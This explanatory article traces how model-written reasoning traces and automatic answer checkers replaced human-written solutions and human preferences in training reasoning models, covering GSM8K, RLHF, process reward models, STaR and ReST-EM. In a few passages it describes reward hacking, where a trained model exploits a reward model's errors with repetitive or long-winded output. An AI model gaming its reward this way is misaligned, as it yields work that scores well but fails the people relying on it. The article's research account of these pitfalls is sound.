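# How model-generated reasoning replaced human-written solutions in the training of language models

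## Where people and models enter the training of a reasoning model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out its working, called a trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Developers build such a model in stages: pretraining on an enormous body of text, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and is adjusted according to their scores. Every stage needs text to learn from, and the stages after pretraining also need some judgement of which text is good. In the early 2020s, people supplied much of both. For mathematics and programming, models now write most of the reasoning and programs do much of the judging.

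A small arithmetic problem shows where people used to be involved in training a reasoning model and where they still are. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? The answer is 9.

### Why the steps come before the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper, tested the effect of giving a model worked examples just before a question. One question described a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the examples gave only questions and answers, the model replied that the cafeteria had 27 apples. When the examples also showed their steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, involved no training. The researchers wrote eight worked examples by hand and reused them across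 several sets of word problems. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. Models far below 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) gained nothing and tended to write fluent steps that made no sense.

Wei and colleagues then tested why the steps helped. To check whether the model only needed more computation, they had it print a row of dots, as long as the equation it would have needed, before the answer. This did no better than answering directly. To check whether the steps merely called up relevant knowledge, they had the model write them after the answer, where they helped less. Printing only the equation helped on one-step and two-step problems but hardly at all on GSM8K. The remaining explanation was that the later steps make use of the earlier ones.

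The design of the network gives a reason for this. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model has to write a late result down as a token and read it back in before the early layers can work from it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate that a single pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, can perform at most 11,662 elementary operations in sequence. Each written token allows another pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth, given T steps of writing, can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

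A good model today may well solve the apple problem in one pass, since it takes only two lines of subtraction and addition. The limit matters on long problems. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) had open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write traces on competition mathematics, then erased the traces and asked for the answers. Accuracy fell by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the sentences of a trace did no harm, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it did. Some of the drop from erasure occurs because a finished trace usually states the answer, which is erased too. Still, the result agrees with the 2022 result from the row of dots that the benefit comes from what the tokens contain rather than from their number alone.

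People mostly no longer need to prompt models for reasoning steps, because models now learn in training to write them. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times each per condition. Many of the non-reasoning models wrote out steps without being asked. Adding "Think step by step" raised average scores by about three percent for two of the three reasoning models, lowered them by about the same amount for the third, and made all three 20 to 80 percent slower.

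### Pretraining

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to give each next token in the training text a higher probability. Nobody asks the model to solve the apple problem. The text may contain thousands of similar problems, some with working and some without, and the model learns to continue all of them, including those with wrong solutions. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), every token has a weight of 1, whatever its quality. The resulting base model can continue a word problem plausibly but has no particular tendency to solve it.

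Until recently, the text used to train language models was written mostly by people. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the pretraining data behind its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) as plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. But some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The data also included mathematics and code, so the base model had been trained on a large amount of step-by-step reasoning before any reinforcement learning began.

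Other developers now deliberately use model-written text in training, on a very large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports pretraining four models on 22 trillion tokens, of which models generated about 10 trillion. Nearly 17 percent of the corpus is problem-solving with explicit reasoning, including traces for 250 million mathematics problems. The team did not check most of these traces against reference answers. It argues that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of sound notation and technique, so an error such as 2 + 2 = 5 is one bad label among many good ones. That argument is reasonable for a stage meant to show the model what mathematical writing looks like, but it would be a poor one for a stage meant to favour right answers.

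*It's All Training* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus in which models wrote all the text, starting from 50,000 Wikipedia articles written by people.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same arithmetic on different text. The data are now pairs, a prompt x and a response y that somebody considers good, and training maximises the average of

log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

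over the tokens of the response, where π is the probability the model gives to each token after everything before it. For the apples, a person writes "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9". If the model puts a probability of 0.2 on "3" after "23 − 20 =", training pushes that figure up, and it does the same for each of the other tokens. The model learns to reproduce the solution. Nothing scores its own attempts, and the only judgement lies in the choice of what went into the dataset.

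The standard example from this period is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who passed a screening test and then wrote demonstrations of good responses. The resulting dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. Most were requests to draft, brainstorm or answer questions, and few involved mathematics, but a person still had to write the whole response, as with the apple solution.

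That labour is the method's weak point. Wei and colleagues had already remarked that a large set of good written reasoning costs much more to make than simple question-and-answer pairs. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add that a fixed set of demonstrations does not adapt when the developer wants something new. They also say that for many requests, people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

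### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, takes advantage of that difference in effort. The model writes two solutions to the apple problem. Solution A works through the steps and ends at 9; solution B announces 27. A person reads both and marks A as better. From many such marks, developers fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number r. The fitting assumes that

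P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.88 that a person prefers A. If the scores are equal, it gives 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

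The reward model then stands in for the people. The model under training, which the literature calls the policy, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The right-hand term penalizes the policy π for moving away from its starting point π₀, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, so a response that has become twice as likely incurs a penalty of 0.69β. Without such a penalty, the policy tends to drift toward unusual text, where the reward model had few training examples and gives high scores by mistake, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Liu and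 colleagues mention repetitive and long-winded responses that score well but that people dislike.

The method is older than InstructGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four model-written samples, and the objective already included the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields up to 36 pairs per ranking. The team collected rankings on 33,000 prompts and ran the reinforcement learning on another 31,000, for which no person wrote or judged any responses. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons, and the reward model predicted the preferred response about 70 percent of the time when tested on labellers whose choices it had not seen.

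### Reinforcement learning from a checker

The apple problem does not need anyone's opinion. Its answer is 9, and a few lines of code can find the last number in a response and compare it. Outcome reinforcement, which many papers call RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), builds on this. The objective is the one above, penalty included, and the only change is where r comes from:

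r(x, y) = 1 if a checker accepts the result, and 0 otherwise.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave the method that name in *Tülu 3* and set it out in this general form, except that their reward for a correct answer was 10 instead of 1. They acknowledged similar earlier work. Their checker for GSM8K works as described in the last paragraph. For instructions that set a constraint, such as a required format, it tests whether the response meets that constraint. For code, the usual checker is a set of software tests.

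On the apple problem, the policy might write eight attempts. The ones that end in 9 get a reward of 1 and become more likely, and the one that ends in 27 gets 0. The checker tests only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches 9 through two errors that cancel also gets 1.

The gains in *Tülu 3* were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5. In a side experiment, adding the reward model's score to the checker's verdict gave worse results than the verdict alone, as one would expect when a noisy estimate is added to a known fact. The penalty for drift was still useful because the checker measures only one kind of success, and the policy's average over a broad set of tests usually fell as it moved further from its starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* later applied this type of reward on a far larger scale, using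 an algorithm called GRPO.

Liu and colleagues explain that RLHF must estimate what people want from their inconsistent choices, whereas a checker gives a clear reward that may be rare. If the policy never reaches the correct answer, 9, every attempt scores 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. Liu and colleagues also regard RLHF and checkers as complements, since no program can decide whether a condolence letter has the right tone. For such tasks, developers still use preferences, or they use written rubrics and other models as judges.

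### Two substitutions

Wang and colleagues show that all of these methods raise or lower the probability of the tokens in some text by some weight. The methods differ in where the text comes from and in what sets the weight. A change in one is separate from a change in the other, and the claim that models' own reasoning replaced RLHF confuses the two.

In supervised fine-tuning, solutions sampled from models replaced demonstrations written by people. The formula for fine-tuning is the same whoever wrote the solution, so a developer can have a model attempt the apple problem many times, keep the attempts that end with the answer 9, and train on those.

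For tasks that a program can check, checkers replaced human preferences as the source of the reward in reinforcement learning.

RLHF never required people to write the reasoning, though the supervised fine-tuning before it did. Contractors at OpenAI wrote responses for the fine-tuning dataset, but once reinforcement learning started, the model wrote every response, as it does under outcome reinforcement. So a developer can switch to model-written solutions and still train against people's preferences, or keep human-written solutions and train against a checker. Many developers combine all of these. *Tülu 3* fine-tuned a model on a mixture of human-written and model-written examples, then trained it on preferences, and then trained it against a checker.

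People can also supply step labels, which fall between a preference and an answer key. A person marks each step in a model's trace as correct or not, so training can reward the process as well as the result.

| Method | What people supply | Who writes the trace | In the apple problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | A solution | A person | "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9, so 9" |
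| RLHF | A preference | The model | "A is better than B" |
| Reinforcement learning with step labels | A step label | The model | "23 − 20 = 3" is correct |
| Outcome reinforcement | A problem and its answer | The model | The question, and the number 9 |

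## Solutions and step grades bought from people

A model that learns by supervised fine-tuning needs solutions to imitate. Between 2017 and 2023, research groups paid people to write out the reasoning for many thousands of mathematics problems, and later to grade reasoning that models had written. The projects struggled first to get good enough data and then to get enough of it. By the end of this period, models were writing the solutions.

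### AQuA-RAT

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues built the first large collection, AQuA-RAT, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). They started with 34,202 multiple-choice problems like those on admission tests such as the GMAT and GRE, each with a short written solution. They then added 70,318 problems by showing crowdworkers five of the original problems at a time and asking them to pick one and write a similar problem with a solution.

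The model had to find a small program of arithmetic operations that led to the answer, and there were far too many possible programs to search with only the answer as a guide. The written solutions narrowed the search because each step took only an operation or two to reach from the last. Trained this way, the model chose the right option for 36.4 percent of the test problems. The standard neural networks that the team tried did no better than guessing among the five options, which gives 20 percent.

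Much of the data was bad, largely because crowdworkers could finish the task by changing a few numbers in an existing problem. In *MathQA* (2019), Amini, Gabriel and colleagues counted 17,294 duplicates among 97,467 training problems. They also found that workers who changed the numbers in a question sometimes left the old ones in the solution, making it wrong. Other solutions omitted most or all of the necessary steps. When the researchers tried to convert the written solutions into formal programs automatically, only 61 percent of the results passed a human check. Ling and colleagues had removed training problems that closely resembled test problems, but they missed some. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) reports near-duplicates in the training data for around 30 percent of the test set.

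Amini and colleagues had crowdworkers build each solution as a program instead of writing prose. Workers picked operations one at a time from a list, software computed each result, and the system accepted only programs that ended close to the right answer. When the researchers tried helping workers by showing them the written solution or the answer, most assembled a program to fit it without reading the problem.

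### GSM8K

For GSM8K, OpenAI chose to collect fewer problems than AQuA-RAT contains and to check them more. The set has 8,500 grade-school word problems, about a twelfth as many as AQuA-RAT, and Wei and colleagues later tested chain-of-thought prompting on it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made it. Freelancers hired through Upwork wrote the first thousand problems and solutions, and the data-labelling company Surge AI supplied the rest. OpenAI instructed writers to explain their work as fully as they could, in their own style, and not to reuse settings or templates. The team computed how similar the problems were to one another and used the scores to give writers feedback.

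GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, generated seed questions that the writers could use unchanged, alter or ignore. So a model contributed to the questions even in this dataset, which became the standard example of human-written reasoning.

Once the set was complete, workers solved every problem again, and nobody re-solved a problem they had written. If the new answer differed from the original, the team fixed or discarded the problem. In a second round on a smaller subset, answers still disagreed on 1.7 percent of the problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimate from this that under 2 percent of the problems contain breaking errors, though they acknowledge that more may contain subtle ones. The check compared final answers, so it would not have caught a muddled explanation that reached the right number.

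The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. OpenAI gave a test from the dataset to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60 percent.

### How far imitation went

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the 7,500 training problems and tested them on the other 1,000. The models often made arithmetic mistakes, so the researchers gave them a calculator that filled in the number after an equals sign. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 percent of the test problems. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model to give only the answer, it solved 5.2 percent. The written steps, which were the expensive part of the data, therefore raised the share of problems solved about fourfold.

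The researchers estimated what it would take to raise the score from 20.6 percent to 80 percent by the same method. If accuracy kept rising in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, the model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Accuracy did not follow a clear line as training data increased, but the team thought the 175-billion-parameter model would need at least 100 times as many training problems, which would mean paying people to write and check about 750,000 solutions.

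Training repeatedly on the same solutions was no substitute for new ones. As the 6-billion-parameter model made more passes through the training set, the share of problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1, in later notation) kept rising slowly. But the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply, as the model became overconfident and its attempts became too similar.

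The extrapolation assumed that the base model would not change. In 2022 a newer DeepMind base model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same human solutions, solved 59 percent of the test problems in one attempt. The apparent shortage of human reasoning in 2021 was therefore partly due to weak pretraining.

### The verifier

Cobbe and colleagues did not buy 750,000 solutions. They trained a second model, the verifier, to recognise good solutions among many that the first model had written. The procedure has three stages:

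1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the human-written solutions for two passes only, so that its attempts stay varied.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known answer.
3. Train the verifier on these labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

The system has no answer key for a test problem, so it needs a verifier instead of a checker. The generator writes 100 solutions, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

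The gain is possible because a generator that can't solve a problem reliably may still solve it occasionally. If it gets a problem right 2 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right solution among 100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The right solution still has to be found, but judging a solution is often easier than producing one.

With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain about equal to a 30-fold increase in size. The larger model with a verifier scored 55 percent on the test the children had taken, nearly twice the accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-3 alone. The second stage also produces 750,000 labelled solutions from 7,500 problems, which matches the hundredfold increase that was needed according to the extrapolation. Many of these solutions are wrong, which is useful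 for training a verifier, and no person had to write or read them.

In RLHF terms, the verifier is a reward model trained on an answer key instead of preferences, and like other reward models, it can give a wrong solution a high score. For the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose with the number of solutions per problem up to about 400, then began to fall because a larger pool was more likely to contain such a solution. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a hint that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning.

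### Grading steps instead of answers

A person who reads a solution can tell where it went wrong, or whether a right answer came from sound steps, which an answer key cannot show. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, examines how useful this extra information is. In the paper's terms, outcome supervision uses only the final answer, while process supervision uses the steps, either through human-written solutions for a model to imitate or through step labels on solutions that a model has written.

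They compared two ways of training the 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version learned from the human-written solutions. The other had only five of them, as examples in its prompt. It wrote its own solutions to the training problems and learned from the ones that reached the right answer. On the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. All figures in the table are percentages.

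| What the model learned from | What chose among the 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Flawed traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
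| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Training on human solutions improved final-answer accuracy by one or two percentage points. Each solution runs to hundreds of tokens, while an answer takes one to four, which is a strong argument against paying for solutions if a developer cares only about the answer. The last column shows an advantage for human solutions, because models trained on answers alone more often had flawed reasoning behind correct answers, but those rates are noisy. The 19.8 percent, for instance, would be 7.9 percent if a flaw counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7 percent if one rater was enough.

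The process reward model in the bottom row was trained on step labels. Graders saw a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. If a trace for the apple problem read "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 8, so the answer is 8", a grader would mark the second step. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The grading produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

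Only 21 of 91 candidate graders passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of them, about a fifth of the labels. The remaining graders agreed with one another 92 percent of the time on where the first mistake was, though most of those solutions came from problems that the model tended to get wrong. They agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a solution with a correct answer also had sound reasoning. Most such solutions are sound, so two graders who approved nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa for these judgments, a measure that is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

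The process reward model barely outperformed the outcome reward model, even though only the process reward model needed human grading. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time and its own training labels only 77 percent. Apparently, recognizing a correct step was easier for the network to learn than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's. The researchers warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can lead to well-rated results more often.

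### PRM800K

Six months later OpenAI reported a clear advantage for step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved from grade-school arithmetic to the much harder problems in MATH, and used models built on GPT-4. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. They could see the final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route. To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75 percent of 30 trial questions, and they were given further test questions throughout the work.

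The team mostly paid labellers to read solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because a reward model learns little from obviously bad solutions. Each selected solution contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed. In a smaller experiment, one label on a solution chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

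The finished reward model gives each step a probability p of being correct, and a solution's score is the product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so three steps at 0.95 give 0.86. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.09, so a single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. The product also slightly disadvantages longer solutions.

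The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems when choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of such techniques, puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8 percent. The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question. It scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

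Lightman and colleagues point out that that comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. A fair comparison would have needed far more human labels than they could afford, so they used the large process reward model to label solutions, then trained small models on the same solutions with different kinds of label. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, which is the cleanest evidence for grading steps, although a model did the grading.

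### Why the two studies differ

Lightman and colleagues say their study differed from DeepMind's in using a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels, and they consider the labels the most important difference. In the DeepMind study, the outcome reward model learned from 96 solutions to each of some 7,000 problems, while step labels covered 1,560 solutions in all. Lightman and colleagues' own curves suggest that a little process supervision should work about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is what Uesato and colleagues found.

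Problem difficulty probably matters too. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so the label "wrong" gives a reward model almost no information, while a step label locates the error. GSM8K solutions are short, so the error could be in only a few steps. Neither study varied difficulty and the number of labels separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The studies also measured somewhat different things. Lightman and colleagues tested only how well a reward model selects among finished solutions and left reinforcement learning for later. Uesato and colleagues used their reward models to train the model further, and step labels gave no advantage in that training. The model got 12.9 percent of answers wrong with step labels and 12.7 percent with the outcome reward model.

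### From writing to judging

Both teams at first asked their graders to do some writing, and both gave it up. Uesato and colleagues asked for a corrected version of each mistaken step. Some corrections gave the result of a calculation before the calculation itself, which is hard for a model that writes from left to right to imitate. Others steered back towards the reference solution when the model had taken a different, valid route. Unlike with labels, the researchers also had no easy way to measure whether two people's corrections agreed. In the first phase of PRM800K, labellers could write their own step when all the model's suggestions were bad. The solutions often got stuck in a series of reasonable remarks that made hardly any progress. For the second phase, which produced about 95 percent of the data, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped grading at the first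 bad step.

By 2023, well before *DeepSeek-R1* made outcome reinforcement widely known, people on the largest project of this kind had stopped writing reasoning and only judged it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) states that hiring experts to label steps is difficult to scale, and proposes producing the labels automatically.

Even with cheaper labels, a process reward model is still a learned judge. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that such models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) says they speed up learning but warns of reward hacking when a model trains directly against their scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that outcome reinforcement uses a checker instead of a learned judge for the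 final answer, while a process reward model brings a learned judge back at every step. This is a good reason to prefer an answer key where a reliable one exists.

### The scores since then

Models have since surpassed all these scores. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) write in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that by January 2025 leading models solved about 95 percent of GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting it. By then, the best scores on MATH had passed 90 percent.

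At that level, mistakes in the human-written problems matter as much as mistakes by the models. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the answers of OpenAI's o3 model with the official answers to 1,000 GSM8K test problems. Among the disagreements, it found 11 wrong official answers and 9 ambiguous questions, close to the original estimate of under 2 percent. Vendrow and colleagues applied a stricter standard. They had several models attempt 300 of the problems and read every one that any model missed. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more, although elsewhere they estimated the share of errors in GSM8K at 5 percent. Some of the models' failures were real, but the share of flawed questions was higher than the error rates reported for leading models on the test.

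## Sampling solutions and keeping those with the right answer

Cobbe and colleagues used their model's right and wrong solutions to train a verifier. A developer can instead skip the verifier and fine-tune the model on its own right solutions. This procedure, rejection sampling, has four steps:

1. Have the model write k traces for each training problem.
2. Compare each final answer with the known answer and keep the traces that match.
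3. Fine-tune the model on the traces that remain.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

People supply the problems, the answers and a few worked examples for the prompt. Uesato and colleagues trained one of their DeepMind models this way. Other groups developed the main variants in 2022 and 2023.

### STaR

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote one reasoning trace per question, always taking the most probable next token. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the traces with right answers, then used the fine-tuned model to write the traces for the next round. They restarted fine-tuning from the original GPT-J each round to avoid overfitting.

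This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a failed problem adds nothing to the data. To get around this, the researchers used rationalisation, which meant putting the right answer in the prompt and asking the model for a trace that led to it. A model that had answered 27 to the apple problem would be given the answer 9 and try to write steps that led there. If it succeeded, the researchers added the trace to the training data without the hint, as though the model had found the solution unaided.

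GPT-J got fewer than 1 percent of two-digit additions right when given only worked examples. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5 percent of sums with up to five digits right, compared with 76.3 percent after fine-tuning on answers without steps. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6 percent with only worked examples, 60.0 percent after fine-tuning on answers without steps, 68.8 percent after STaR, and 72.5 percent after STaR with rationalisation. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0 percent after fine-tuning on answers alone. On GSM8K, STaR reached only 10.7 percent after 46 rounds, compared with 5.8 percent for fine-tuning on answers, and rationalisation accounted for 0.6 points of STaR's score.

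Zelikman and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-J on human-written steps, so their paper does not show whether the model's own traces were as good for training. They were probably worse on GSM8K, where a GPT-3 model of the same size that Cobbe and colleagues trained on human solutions solved 20.6 percent of the problems, although it was a different base model. For CommonsenseQA, 20 crowdworkers ranked explanations and were 74 percent more likely to prefer STaR's to human-written ones. Zelikman and colleagues took this as evidence that it is hard to get good written reasoning from crowdworkers, and did not claim that the model reasoned as well as a person.

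The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. The older and smaller GPT-2 could not get started even on addition.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba ran a single round with many more samples in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then had each model write 100 traces per training problem, sampling with some randomness so that the traces would differ. After discarding traces with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, they kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the base model on these traces and the human solutions together.

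Adding sampled solutions to the human ones raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9 to 41.7 percent and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 43.0 to 49.1 percent, but did not improve the 33-billion-parameter model. The largest model solved the training problems most often, averaging 88.7 correct traces out of 100, but these contained only 2.78 distinct solutions per problem, compared with 5.25 for the smallest model. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the largest model had memorised the human solutions and mostly repeated them.

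Pooling traces from four models of 7 and 13 billion parameters gave nearly 13 distinct solutions per problem, and training on them raised the smallest model's accuracy to 49.3 percent. Part of that gain comes from a small model learning from larger ones. The variety of solutions also mattered, since a pool that included the smaller models' traces helped the 33-billion-parameter model too, which reached 57.9 percent.

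### ReST-EM

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) left human solutions out of the training data and ran several rounds of sampling and training. They applied their method, ReST-EM, to two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a programming dataset with software tests.

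The models did better on both collections when trained on their own solutions than on human ones. Singh and colleagues report gains of 6.34 points on MATH and 6.4 points on APPS for the largest models they tested. The comparison favoured the model-written data, which had up to ten solutions per problem, while the human data usually had one. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on about 5,000 MATH problems, with one solution per problem in each set. The model-written solutions still gave the better result, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would have written.

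On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round, and the larger model reached 41.9 percent after three rounds. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3 percent, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than drawing more samples at the start. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy while training accuracy continued to rise. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS supplied less than a third as many problems as MATH.

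| Method | Starting model | Traces per problem | Compared with human solutions | When gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | Not tested | After 46 rounds on GSM8K |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | LLaMA, 7 to 33 billion | 100 | 5.8 points better at 7 billion, no better at 33 billion | Only one round |
| ReST-EM | PaLM 2, two sizes | 32 on MATH, 64 on APPS | Better, even with one solution per problem | Mostly after round 1 on MATH; worse in round 2 on APPS |

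### Why this is already reinforcement learning

All three methods use supervised fine-tuning, yet they approximately maximise the same reward as outcome reinforcement. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes trace y, and let r(y) be 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible traces, which is simply the model's chance p of solving the problem. Training increases it by following its gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises it fastest. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

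∇E[r] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)].

The last expression is an average over the model's own traces, so a developer can estimate it by sampling. Wrong traces have r = 0, so they contribute nothing. Each right trace contributes ∇log π(y), the same as it would in supervised fine-tuning. If one of four attempts at the apple problem is right, the estimate is a quarter of the fine-tuning gradient on that attempt.

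Fine-tuning on valid traces has the same update direction as REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, with rewards of 0 and 1. Zelikman and colleagues derived this for STaR, and *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves it in general.

The match is exact only while the model is the same one that wrote the traces. Rejection sampling makes many updates on one batch, and each update changes the model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that fine-tuning then maximises only a lower bound on the expected reward. If a right trace has become u times as likely since the model wrote it, it should count u times in the expected reward, but fine-tuning in effect counts it 1 + log u times, which is never more than u. The two numbers are equal at u = 1, but they are 2 and 1.69 at u = 2, and 10 and 3.30 at u = 10. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025)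 explains that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the version that produced the samples.

A new round of sampling resets u to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning samples continually, while ReST-EM samples once per round. Singh and colleagues identify this as the key difference between the two methods.

### The drift towards easy problems

The number of correct traces a problem yields is proportional to how often the model already solves it. With four independent attempts, a problem the model solves 25 percent of the time has a 68 percent chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of yielding at least one correct trace. For a problem it solves 1 percent of the time, the chance is 4 percent. Given 1,000 problems of each kind, the model would produce about 1,000 correct traces for the easier ones and 40 for the harder ones, so the harder problems would make up half of the problem set but less than 4 percent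 of the training data.

*DART-Math* (2024) found this drift toward easier problems in a dataset that another group had published, made by rejection sampling from MATH. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels had the most problems, but the synthetic version lost more than half of them, and only 10.5 percent of its samples came from that level. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write 192 traces for each of 100 counting problems, 34 of them hard. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct traces came from the hard problems.

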